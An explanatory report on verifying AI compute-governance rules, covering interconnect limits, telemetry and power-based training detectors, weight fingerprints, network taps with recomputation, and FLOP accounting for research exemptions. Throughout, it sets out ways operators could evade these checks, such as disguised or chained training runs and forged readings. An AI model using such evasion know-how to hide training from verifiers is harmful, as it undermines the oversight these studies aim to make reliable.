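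Pods also cannot be too large. One pod of 128 H100s, running at 40 per cent of its peak, would take about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP on its own. A pod of 1,024 would take about nine months, without using the slow link. A rule would have to cap a pod's aggregate TPP as well as its number of chips, because newer chips are faster.

### The objection from reinforcement learning

The case for limiting links assumes that the forbidden training consists mostly of exchanging gradients. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating rollouts, which a pod can do within any limit that allows inference. The pod can then send the rollouts as text to other hardware, which can use them to update the weights.

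Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a developer could generate rollouts on the 95 per cent of its computing power that is under verification, and calculate the training updates on the remaining 5 per cent, in hidden data centres. Training might then continue about as efficiently as before. The 5 per cent figure is a guess at how much computing power a state could hide, based partly on the record of intelligence agencies, whose counts of hidden weapons have had a median error of 15 per cent. The estimate comes from about a week's study of published results, not from an experiment.

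At the hypothetical site, all 10,000 chips could therefore work on a forbidden model with the help of about 530 chips elsewhere. Those 530 could operate openly in a country without such a rule, or at a university whose research exemption lets it train. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar worry about synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. If producing the data takes most of the computing and the weight changes take little, limits on interconnect would not hinder most of the work.

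There are three main replies, and each adds something to the limit on speed.

The verifier could restrict what leaves the pods to text that the declared model would have produced. A cap on volume would be of little use, because a rollout is about as long as an ordinary answer. Verifiers could test compliance by recording the traffic and rerunning a sample of it. Even a small leak matters, because developers can train on only the most useful rollouts. Clymer thinks the share of traffic that escapes the check would have to fall below 0.01 per cent, whereas about 1 per cent escaped in prototypes.

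The verifier could also check which models the pods run. If it can show that the declared model accounts for more than 95 per cent of the computing, too little is left for rollouts to be worthwhile.

The third is to control weight updates. Developers have to replace the model that generates rollouts with newer versions as it learns, and a slow link makes this difficult. At 1 Mbit/s, loading a new copy of a 70-billion-weight model takes 13 days. Developers could get around this by sending only the changes or using smaller models, so Clymer also suggests erasing the pods' memory every few minutes and reloading only an approved model.

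Clymer judges that any one of the three, done to this standard, would probably make training with current algorithms impractical, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way around it, assuming AI systems do not speed up the research. When he first wrote, he knew of no prototype that met any of the thresholds. In a later note, he is more hopeful about recomputing outputs and checking the contents of the chips' memory.

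A speed limit is attractive largely because it doesn't require knowing what the operator is running, but all three of these replies do. The exemption's text can help a little by specifying that generating rollouts for training does not count as exempt inference. The traffic would look the same, but an operator caught doing this could not claim to have misunderstood the rule.

### Checking that the limit is still in force

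Pods of 128 would divide the hypothetical site's 10,000 chips into 78 full groups and one of 16. For each pod, the operator would give the inspector a plan showing every network port and where its cable goes. The inspector would pick some pods at random and follow the cables by hand. Every route out of the pod has to pass through the device that limits its speed, including easily forgotten routes such as the separate management network that technicians usually use to restart servers. The MIRI team's prototype did not monitor that network.

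One overlooked route between clusters can be enough to defeat limits on the links between chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as a bridge, carrying combined gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The bridge might also be wireless. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 Mbit/s, about the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to take part in training, and suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

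Switch settings are weaker evidence than cabling. An ordinary network switch can limit a port to 1 Mbit/s, but an administrator can lift the limit with a command and restore it before an inspection. The inspector can read the current setting and the history of changes, though the operator may be able to edit both. Adding a high-speed cable or changing a physical switch is harder to do unnoticed, especially on camera. Scher and Thiergart also want inspectors to monitor the supply of approved cables and limiters, so that nobody can substitute a faster part that looks the same.

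Seals can cover the limiter, its switch and any unused ports. According to an abstract reproduced by ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research papers, hardware checks should aim to make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks do, rather than impossible. Seals meet that standard, but repairs complicate their use. O'Gara and colleagues list the secure replacement of broken chips in a fixed pod as an unsolved problem.

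The inspector can also test the link by sending a 100 MB file from one pod to another, which should take more than 13 minutes at 1 Mbit/s. This shows only that the known link is slow on that day. For the months between visits, the verifier needs a traffic counter that the operator cannot reset, preferably in a sealed device on the cable. A 1 Mbit/s link can carry at most 10.8 GB a day in each direction, so a higher total means that the link exceeded its limit. Running totals also include short bursts that fall between speed readings.

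Loading a model is the one legitimate reason for a large transfer. Scher and Thiergart would allow the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 gigabits per second, a 140 GB model transfers in about 3 seconds, so a one-minute window is ample. An hour-long window would let through 180 terabytes. The window can also be limited to incoming data, since loading a model sends almost nothing out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest placing the model on a server that the verifier trusts and checking it there before it goes to the pods.

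If such a limit had been in force at the hypothetical site, starting the July run would have taken more than a new program. To restore the old speed, someone would have had to bypass the limiters on 31 pods for ten weeks and reinstate them before December, all under cameras and without leaving a broken seal or a counter total higher than the limit allowed. The site could still have generated rollouts for a model trained elsewhere without bypassing the limiters.

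## Checking what the chips compute

To catch rollouts, or training that fits inside a single pod, a verifier needs evidence of what the chips are running. Some methods use measurements, such as power draw, that reveal almost nothing about the operator's business. Others have to process customers' requests, though no person needs to read them.

### Telemetry

*Telemetry* here means readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, which show how hard a chip is working but not what it is working on. A classifier, a program that sorts readings into categories, can use them to guess whether the chip is training a model, partly because training takes more operations, and so more energy, per token than running a trained model does.

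In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built such a classifier for nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop part to the B200. They took nine readings a second apart from the chips' built-in counters during 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours in all. Of these, 867 were training (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency. The classifier correctly classified 98.2 per cent of the 30-second windows. It missed 1.1 per cent of the training and flagged 3.1 per cent of everything else as training.

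If those error rates held at the hypothetical site, an undisguised July run would be obvious. The classifier would flag about 3,960 of the 4,000 training chips and about 180 of the 6,000 chips serving customers. But it would also flag about 300 chips at any moment at an honest site of the same size, so a single flag is weak evidence of training.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. After it had trained on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. A real cheat would try something new, so they also tested each family of disguises on a classifier that had learned only from the others. Five of the 20 families brought detection below 90 per cent:

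| Disguise | Detection before the classifier learned from any disguises | Detection after it learned from other disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Running the chip at low load | 11% | 59% |
| A control program that steers the chip's load | 0% | 80% |
| A little training mixed into a lot of inference | 52–60% | 87% |
| Mixing by a cheat who has studied the classifier, training the whole model | Not tested | 87% |
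| The same, but training with LoRA | Not tested | 43% |

Training spread over several chips was harder to hide, and the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of it. But the largest machine tested was one server with eight chips, and the disguises used ordinary AI software rather than custom code for the chip.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that mixing in inference slows training too much to be worthwhile for the largest models. That slowdown may not prevent forbidden training at a big exempt site, which has chip-hours to spare. If the hypothetical operator used a tenth of every chip's time for training, its 10,000 chips would finish the forbidden run in about 290 days, ignoring time lost switching between training and inference.

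The operator could also forge the readings, since they come from chips and software it controls. A verifier can avoid this by clamping its own current probe to the chip's power cable, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) do in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that their classifier identified training with 97 per cent accuracy on kinds of model it had not seen. It caught only 48 to 88 per cent of LoRA training mixed into inference, but a second test that looks for individual weight updates raised this to at least 98 per cent.

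Kimpson's own detector learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. In tests on a single H200 with a small language model, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training hidden in five different ways. It also caught all 188 bursts of training that he inserted into inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Across 10,000 chips, that would be more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to establish a rate.

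This detector needs a clean recording of the declared work, made on the operator's own chips, and the operator can contaminate it by secretly training during the recording. In Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss the best-hidden run completely. The added training caused no extra alarms, so the verifier would have had no sign of trouble. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording, repeat it over several days, and later test the detector with known training that closely resembles the declared work. An alarm also shows only that the work is undeclared, not that it is training, because ordinary scientific calculations set off the detector too.

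### What a power meter can rule out

A verifier might need to know only how much computing the chips did, not what kind. It could try to estimate the amount from energy use, since every operation uses some energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia's A100 to calculate how much hidden computing a perfect power meter would miss, and the result was discouraging.

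Verification is difficult because operations use different amounts of energy. On the A100, a 32-bit operation on awkward numbers used 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and an 8-bit operation on zeros used 0.8. Even if the verifier knows that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation can use from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules, depending mostly on the values.

Suppose the operator does its declared work at the low end of the energy range, 1.1 picojoules per operation. The verifier has to accept up to 2.2 picojoules, since honest work could have used that much. The operator can use the difference for hidden work, which can take as little as 0.5 picojoules per operation in 8-bit numbers. It can therefore hide about two operations for each one it declares, as long as the machine has time to run them.

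In the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's full capacity in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100 because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. This is an upper bound, and there may be no real schedule that reaches it, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed one that hides at least 41 per cent. If the same share could be hidden on the hypothetical site's H100s, the hidden work would total about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, 13 times the forbidden run.

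Other researchers measure how busy a chip is by giving it test computations. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) uses changes in timing and memory delays for cases where the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host computer. These signals indicate how heavily the chip is being used but are not enough to identify a model.

### Fingerprints of the weights

Since only training changes a model's weights, a record of the weights over time would distinguish it from inference directly. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme built on such records, and much later work starts from it. It has four steps:

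1. Now and then, the chip's *firmware* (its built-in control software) logs a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample of chips and read their logs.
4. For each fingerprint, the operator must supply a transcript that explains it. The two sides then check, by repeating parts of the training, that this transcript would have produced those weights.

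The fingerprint is a cryptographic *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can recover the file from the hash. The inspectors can therefore compare fingerprints without seeing the model.

An exempt inference site would be easy to check with Shavit's scheme, because each fingerprint should match a model on the approved list and change only when the operator installs another. At the hypothetical site, the 4,000 chips would have logged new weights all summer, and the operator would have had no transcript of permitted use to explain them. The scheme would also expose a site that generates rollouts for a model trained elsewhere, if the operator kept loading new versions of that model.

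Shavit presented this as a high-level design with open problems. One is finding a reliable way to confirm that a transcript produced the weights. Another is that hundreds of thousands of chips were sold before 2023 without the necessary security features, which may be impossible to add later.

Three years later, the central component is still missing. Chips such as the H100 can sign a statement about the firmware they started with, but that statement does not record which weights they have held. Kimpson and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip's counters, and monitoring firmware that can attest to its own integrity, "do not yet exist". If the operator owns the hardware, Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would need both, along with a signed channel to the verifier that prevents the operator from replaying old readings.

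### What a chip's signature proves

Suppose a chip signs a statement that it is chip 4711, started with firmware F, and held weights with fingerprint W at noon on 9 July. As with location attestation, the signature ties the statement to chip 4711's secret key, and a random number from the verifier shows that the statement is new.

To believe the statement, the verifier has to trust the manufacturer to have put the key in one chip and kept no copy, to have designed the chip so that its owner cannot extract the key, and to have written firmware that reports the weights accurately. A signature from one chip is also no evidence about the chip next to it.

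A US official checking a data centre in Malaysia may be content to trust Nvidia on these points, but a Chinese inspector probably would not be. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft published by MIRI, Cankaya says rival states are unlikely to trust any commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, or even its own government. He cites research on how a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. Because the layout stays the same, even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

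He suggests taking the evidence from outside the chip instead. As in Shavit's proposal, the operator stores detailed records and the verifier later checks a random sample, but devices on the network cables do the recording.

### Where to put the taps

A *network tap* copies the traffic on a data link. *North-south* traffic runs between a data centre and the outside world, and includes customers' questions and the model's answers. *East-west* traffic runs between machines inside the data centre, and includes gradients, intermediate results and models being loaded from storage.

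The links between chips in a group carry far more data than the group sends out, and they cannot tolerate much delay. In a research note updated in April 2026, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 H100-class chips produces about 385,000 tokens a second. Each token leaves in a package of about 250 bytes, nearly all of it formatting, so the group's output is less than 1 gigabit per second. An ordinary network card can handle ten times that.

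| Tapped link | What a tap can record | Estimated cost as a share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Between the data centre and the outside | Requests, answers and administrators' commands | About 0.01% |
| Between chips and storage | The models and data that the chips load and save | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between chips, on optical cables | A random sample of gradients and intermediate results | 0.2–1.5% |

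To leave a wide margin, Cankaya assumes 100 times his estimate of the traffic on outside links, which brings the equipment cost for 200,000 chips to $885,000. He compares this with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. His equipment figures cover materials but not guards, inspections or development. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar devices to record trading.

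Optical taps inside the building miss traffic that travels over copper, and this gap is growing. Light in an optical fibre is easy to split, but chips in the same rack often communicate over copper, which is much harder to tap. Nvidia's racks of 72 chips use copper for these links, so a cheat could train a model across a whole rack without any traffic reaching an optical tap.

### One request, from the customer to the check

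On 9 July, a customer's chatbot at the hypothetical site receives a question about a lease. Taps cover every link out of the building. Cankaya's design would check that question as follows.

During capture, a tap copies all traffic on the link that carries both the question and the answer. It does not identify where one request ends and the next begins.

**Commitment.** The tap computes a hash for each small group of data packets and sends out only the hashes. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator and the verifier identical copies of the hashes. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, which assures it that the tap is not leaking anything else. This commits the operator to its copy of the July traffic, because if it later changed that copy, the hashes would no longer match those the verifier already holds.

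**Storage.** The operator keeps the full traffic and a list matching each request to its hashes. At Cankaya's rates, the site's 10,000 chips would generate about 320 terabytes a day before compression. He expects operators to be able to store this, although privacy law may limit how long they can keep it.

In December the verifier picks hashes at random, and one of them happens to be for the lease question. The operator could not have known in July which requests would be checked, so it could not have handled only those honestly.

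The operator sends the question, the answer and its technical records to an isolated facility inside its own data centre. The facility, perhaps only three racks, has no outside connection except the controlled links for challenges and results. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have a computer there that they trust, and the three computers are built from different parts. Each computer checks that the traffic matches the July hashes, then has the declared model answer the question again. A fast AI chip can generate this second answer even if nobody trusts it, because it receives only the question and so cannot fake a match with the recorded answer.

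If the new answer matches the recorded one and all three computers agree, the facility releases a brief confirmation. The question and answer stay inside the facility.

The check fails outright if the operator cannot produce traffic that matches the hash. It also fails if the new answer differs from the original, in which case the records may be wrong, a machine may have malfunctioned, or another model may have produced the original. If the three computers disagree, no result leaves the facility and the disagreement needs investigation.

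A successful match shows that the declared model produced the answer, but not why the customer wanted it. The rerun would also match if the customer were a laboratory collecting rollouts from the declared model to train a model abroad. To catch this, the verifier would have to inspect the content of the traffic, for example by having an AI system inside the facility search it for thousands of scored exercises. Cankaya's design includes such inspection software, but he lists whether it can resist deliberate deception as an open research question.

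The system is still a proposal, and nobody has yet demonstrated the full chain. Cankaya published the draft partly so that specialists could correct it. One missing part is a tamper-resistant device that removes hidden signals from packet timing and headers. He roughly estimates that a cheat could still secretly send about 100 bits a second past well-designed taps. That would be around six tokens a second, far too few for large-scale rollouts, but the estimate needs testing on real traffic.

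### Why a rerun may give a different answer

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

AI chips add up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the chip, the software, how the operator has divided the model between chips, and how many requests the chips are handling together. The order can slightly change the result. Sometimes two possible next words are so nearly tied that this small change decides between them, and the rest of the answer can then change too. Comparing hashes can't show that two answers are nearly identical, because even a small difference between them produces unrelated hashes.

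One solution is to accept small differences and use a statistical test to check whether the declared model could plausibly have given the recorded answer. This takes little compute, but a cheat can still hide a message by choosing among plausible answers. That matters for rollouts, where Clymer thinks even 1 per cent of unchecked traffic is too much.

The other solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya argues that the operator only has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the model is divided and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number. He has demonstrated exact reproduction in software for Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights. The largest commercial models are far bigger, and the program is a proof of concept that nobody has yet optimised for speed.

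### An unexplained block of computing time

Rerunning requests can confirm that 6,000 of the chips did what the operator said. The forbidden training run on the other 4,000 generated no requests to rerun. Its gradients stayed inside the building, so taps on the outside links did not record them.

The verifier can still find unexplained chip-hours by estimating how many went to customer requests. The reruns show how much computing a typical request takes, and multiplying this by the number of recorded requests gives a rough total. From July to September, customer requests account for the work of about 6,000 chips, leaving nearly 7 million chip-hours unexplained.

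The operator might say that the 4,000 chips were idle. A power meter can test this claim, even though it is poor at measuring how much work a chip does. The A100 in Kimpson and colleagues' tests drew 63 to 96 watts when idle, and a chip in heavy use draws several times as much. Ten weeks of high power draw would disprove the operator's claim.

The operator might say that the chips were serving customers. The verifier then asks for the requests, whose hashes should have arrived in July. An operator planning to cheat could have sent made-up answers through the taps during the summer. But answers would pass a rerun only if the declared model had really computed them, and that takes the chip time the operator wanted to save. Sending the same stored answer thousands of times would take less computation, so the isolated facility should also look for duplicates.

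The hardest explanation to check is internal work. The operator may say that it was testing its own chatbot and sent no data outside the building, which could easily be true. The verifier can check this only if the operator had to log such work at the time, with inputs and outputs recorded so that someone can rerun it, or if there are network taps inside the building.

An operator could avoid a conspicuous gap by spreading the training thinly between real requests. Reruns help detect this because they let the verifier measure how much energy the declared work should have taken and compare that with the power meter's reading. Under their most favourable assumptions, Kimpson and colleagues reduce the hidden share of the machine's capacity from 116 per cent to 5.9 per cent. At the hypothetical site, 5.9 per cent over a year is about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the forbidden run. At a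 site with fewer than about 5,000 chips, the same uncertainty would be too small to hide the run.

The verifier could also try to leave no room for a second model by filling all the unused memory with random data. It would then ask for randomly chosen pieces of that data, with a deadline too short for the operator to fetch them from elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that filling a pod's fast memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. The method is at an early stage, and to Cankaya's knowledge, nobody has shown that such a test, run over a network, can distinguish one server's memory from a neighbouring server's.

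### Chips that run only approved code

All the methods so far look for forbidden work while it runs or afterwards. A chip could instead block that work from starting. Phones and game consoles already check that an approved party has signed a program before running it. An exempt AI chip could likewise run only programs signed by the regulator, which would sign inference programs but not training programs.

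The regulator would first have to establish that an inference program cannot be used for training. This is hard because a flexible program might let its user assemble a training step from permitted multiplications. Operators also change their software often to make it faster. If each new version needed weeks of review, the exemption would be burdensome even for an honest company.

If chips already in data centres lack a lock that their owner cannot remove, someone would have to design new chips, and Cankaya puts the lead time for AI hardware in years. The lock would also depend on the manufacturer, as a signed log does. Hobbyists have broken the locks on several game consoles, where far less was at stake. Even if the lock worked, an approved inference program could still generate rollouts.

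### Proving the result without showing the data

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The operator could use one to prove that the declared model produced the answer about the lease, while keeping the weights and the customer's question secret. The verifier could check the proof on its own computer, so neither side would need an isolated facility with hardware from three suppliers.

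Proving a computation takes much longer than running it. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that proves the output of a language model with 13 billion weights. By the rule of thumb of two operations per weight, an A100 would take about half a second to process 2,048 tokens without a proof. Proving the result took 803 seconds on the same kind of chip, nearly 2,000 times as long. One chip could therefore prove about 108 such requests a day.

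Proving every request would be impractical, but proving a sample may be feasible. If zkLLM's measured trend continues, proving the computation of a model 100 times larger would take only ten times as much work.

The proofs work with whole numbers, but AI chips use rounded decimals. To match a chip's answer exactly, a proof would also have to cover every rounding step, which Cankaya calls an open problem. Standard systems hide the weights but reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which companies may also consider secret.

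A proof about one answer also does not account for the rest of the site's computing. The operator could prove its answer to every customer request and still train models on other chips. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 result that a "hollow" model can pass such proofs with little compute, which would presumably free even more chip time for other work.

### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of verification for international agreements. One layer is security features built into the chips, such as signed logs. Two use separate devices: network taps, and sensors that measure power or other physical signals. The other three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others.

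At the hypothetical site, someone with a stolen key could forge the chips' logs but could not use it to change the current in their power cables. A well-disguised run might fool the current probes, but the operator would still lack the customer requests needed to explain 7 million chip-hours. The engineers who started the run in July would also know about it, and any of them might tell someone.

The technical layers share some weak points. Taps and current probes both depend on inspectors to make sure no cable bypasses them, so a corrupt inspector could undermine both.

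| Method | Question it answers | Readiness | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using the chip's own readings | Does this look like training? | Tested on single servers with up to eight chips | The operator forges the readings or invents a new disguise |
| Current probe with a recording of declared work | Does this look like the declared work? | Tested on one chip with one small model | The operator trains during the recording |
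| Power meter | How much work could the chips have done? | Measured on A100s | Cheap operations leave room for hidden ones |
| Signed log of weight fingerprints | Which models did the chip hold, and did they change? | Design from 2023; the trusted firmware does not exist | Someone extracts a key, or the manufacturer is not trustworthy |
| Network taps with recomputation | Did the declared model produce this output? | Parts exist; nobody has demonstrated the whole system | Work that sends nothing past a tap |
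| Chips that run only approved code | Can an unapproved program start? | Needs suitable locks and a review process for software | An approved program turns out to be able to train, or generates rollouts |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Did the declared model produce this output, without anyone seeing the data? | Works for models with 13 billion weights, nearly 2,000 times slower than inference | Says nothing about other work on the chips |

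## Checking research exemptions, where training is itself allowed

Evidence of training is evidence of diversion at a site that may only run finished models. But researchers at a university laboratory train models all the time, to test a new way of reading medical scans or to find out why a model makes mistakes. A current probe would correctly detect training there, but the verifier would still not know whether the laboratory had broken the rule.

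Because a research exemption allows training, it has to limit the size, purpose or method of that training. A limit on purpose might allow models for medical imaging but not general-purpose chatbots, and a limit on method might allow only known training techniques. Size is the easiest of the three to express as a number.

Suppose a rule exempts university laboratories as long as no training run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP. A laboratory with 1,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, more than 12 times the limit, so counting the chips isn't enough to verify that the laboratory has kept each training run within the limit.

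### Limiting a run, a site or a project

A limit on the compute used in each training run interferes least with research. The laboratory records when each run began and ended, which chips it used, how many FLOP it took, and which weights it started and finished with. A laboratory can evade the limit by splitting a large run into pieces and declaring each piece as a separate experiment.

A yearly ceiling on a facility's total computation requires a record of all its chip-hours. Many computing centres already have much of this record because they allot each project a fixed number of node-hours (hours on one server), as *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out. At a very small site, the verifier may only have to count the chips, since thirty-one H100s running all year at their full 16-bit speed would not quite reach 10²⁴ FLOP. For the laboratory with 1,000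 chips, though, a yearly total of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would permit either fifty runs of 10²³ or one run five times the permitted size. A cheat could also train half a model in December and the other half in January, or have several universities each do part of the training and send the weights to the next.

Under prior approval, researchers name the project and submit its code, data, starting weights and expected FLOP before they begin. The verifier then compares this plan with what the chips ran, which gives it a chance to notice that an "experiment" is part of a larger training run. The verifier could still miss this if twenty professors apply separately, each with a plausible research question, and each continues training the previous professor's model.

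### Twenty small runs that make one large one

Developers routinely save a model's weights during training so that they can resume from them if a machine fails. A developer who wanted to cheat would only have to stop after 10²³ FLOP, declare the run finished, and start the next run from the saved weights.

Suppose the laboratory trains a model with 70 billion weights this way. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, a run of 10²³ FLOP covers about 240 billion tokens and takes 1,000 H100s almost three days. The laboratory declares twenty such runs, perhaps calling one a study of legal text and the next a study of arithmetic. It reports the correct number of FLOP for every run, and each is a tenth of the ceiling. After two months the laboratory has trained one model on 4.8 trillion tokens with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the ceiling.

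An honest laboratory might also declare 20 runs of 10²³ FLOP each, training one base model and then 19 variations that each start from that base. The number of runs, their sizes and the site's total would be the same, but no model would have been trained with more than 2 × 10²³ FLOP in total.

### The ancestry of a model's weights

To tell these laboratories apart, the verifier needs a record of where each run's starting weights came from. For every run, the laboratory logs a fingerprint of the starting weights, a fingerprint of the final weights, and the FLOP used. If the starting fingerprint matches the final fingerprint of an earlier run, the verifier adds that run's FLOP to the total, and repeats this until it reaches a run that started from random weights.

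| Run | Chained runs start from | FLOP behind the model | Variations start from | FLOP behind the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random numbers | 1 × 10²³ | Random numbers | 1 × 10²³ |
| 2 | Run 1 | 2 × 10²³ | Run 1 | 2 × 10²³ |
| 3 | Run 2 | 3 × 10²³ | Run 1 | 2 × 10²³ |
| 10 | Run 9 | 1 × 10²⁴ | Run 1 | 2 × 10²³ |
| 11 | Run 10 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Run 1 | 2 × 10²³ |
| 20 | Run 19 | 2 × 10²⁴ | Run 1 | 2 × 10²³ |

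If the ceiling applies to the sum, the chain breaks it at run 11.

The sum is less simple when models are merged. If a researcher averages the weights of two variations that both came from run 1, adding their totals gives 4 × 10²³, but that counts run 1 twice. The correct total is 3 × 10²³. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns of this double-counting. It proposes a secure processor for each AI chip, which would attach a "receipt" for the computing to every intermediate result. A verifier could trace the receipts back to the random starting point and add them up.

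Nobody has built this for large models. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working tool on a much smaller scale. It signs a record linking a dataset, the training settings and the resulting model, so that someone else can check the files against the record. It handles classification and prediction from tables and images, and does not train language models.

A cheat could try to break the chain by claiming that run 11 started from random numbers. A program normally generates those numbers from a short seed, so the verifier can ask for the seed and generate them again. The cheat could also shuffle the order of the model's internal units, which would change its fingerprint completely without changing its behavior. Run 11 would then seem to start from a file that no earlier run had produced. The safest rule is to accept a starting file only if it comes from a seed, a logged run or a known published model.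 The verifier can then rerun a sampled stretch of training to test whether the declared start leads to the declared result.

Leaving a run out of the log is harder to hide. Baker and colleagues suggest accounting for compute with signed workload certificates, each tied to the chip-hours the workload used. A missing run would then leave about 69,000 chip-hours unaccounted for.

Published models need their own rule because many took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If that compute counted toward a new project's total, a student who fine-tuned one for an afternoon would exceed the ceiling. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes excluding the compute used to create free, openly available resources. A developer could exploit this exclusion by publishing its own half-trained model and then continuing to train it with the count reset to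 zero. To prevent this, the paper suggests still counting the compute for anything the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for example within six months.

### Computing that reaches a model through data

Weight ancestry misses computing that benefits a model without contributing weights. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". The student can start from random weights, so its ancestry looks short even if the teacher took a lot of computing to train.

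For example, the laboratory could use 9 × 10²³ FLOP to train a teacher with 70 billion weights, another 1.4 × 10²³ to have it write a trillion tokens, and 9 × 10²³ to train the student. Both models would stay under 10²⁴ FLOP, but about 1.9 × 10²⁴ would have gone into the student in total.

Casper and colleagues would count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system, including on the teacher and on producing data. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that was one of V3's teachers. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidelines would also include teachers, while the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends narrower accounting that leaves them out.

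Casper and colleagues would also count abandoned branches, which are not part of the final model's weight ancestry. If a laboratory tries 50 settings and keeps the best model, the 49 discarded models helped to produce the final model but are not its ancestors.

Full counting can burden honest researchers. If ten students learn from one teacher, counting all of the teacher's FLOP toward each student could push all ten over the ceiling. But dividing the teacher's FLOP by ten would let a cheat add nine worthless students to reduce the FLOP counted toward the real one. Full counting seems the better choice for a verifier, provided that a laboratory can apply for an exception.

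The ancestry record therefore also has to cover datasets and the model that generated each one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns of a related problem, "FLOP laundering", where an operator disguises the results of earlier computing as ordinary outside data. It suggests logging the amount and fingerprint of all data that enters a cluster, and estimates that a log covering a million sources would take only about 30 megabytes. The fingerprint does not reveal how much computing went into the data, and a laboratory that buys data or queries another company's model may not know either. Casper and colleagues would accept a justified estimate in such cases and would set a separate limit on cost, since an invoice is easier to audit than a supplier's chips.

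### The draft agreement of November 2025

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty with the most detailed rules for small and medium training runs. They work at MIRI, the institute behind the 2026 interconnect tests, and want the United States and China to lead a halt to the development of more capable general AI. They say the political will for such a halt does not exist.

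| Computing used | New model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Report and approval | Report and approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report and approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The ban starts slightly below the amount of compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A technical body may make exceptions for work such as safety tests, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and these exceptions may include training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

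Before a run that needs approval, the technical body sees all the code and data and an estimate of the run's FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve in writing. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

The definitions and the article on training give no rule for adding up successive runs. In the chain of twenty, the first run would count as a new model and the other 19 as further training, so each would be within its limit. The inspectors would probably notice, since they see the code, and they can refuse approval. But runs just under 10²² FLOP need no approval, and a laboratory with 1,000 H100s can finish one in about seven hours. A little over a hundred of these runs, one after another, would total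 more than 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

The draft addresses this by controlling the chips. It requires any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility, a limit about one forty-seventh of the US threshold for remote access. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, assuming 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed.

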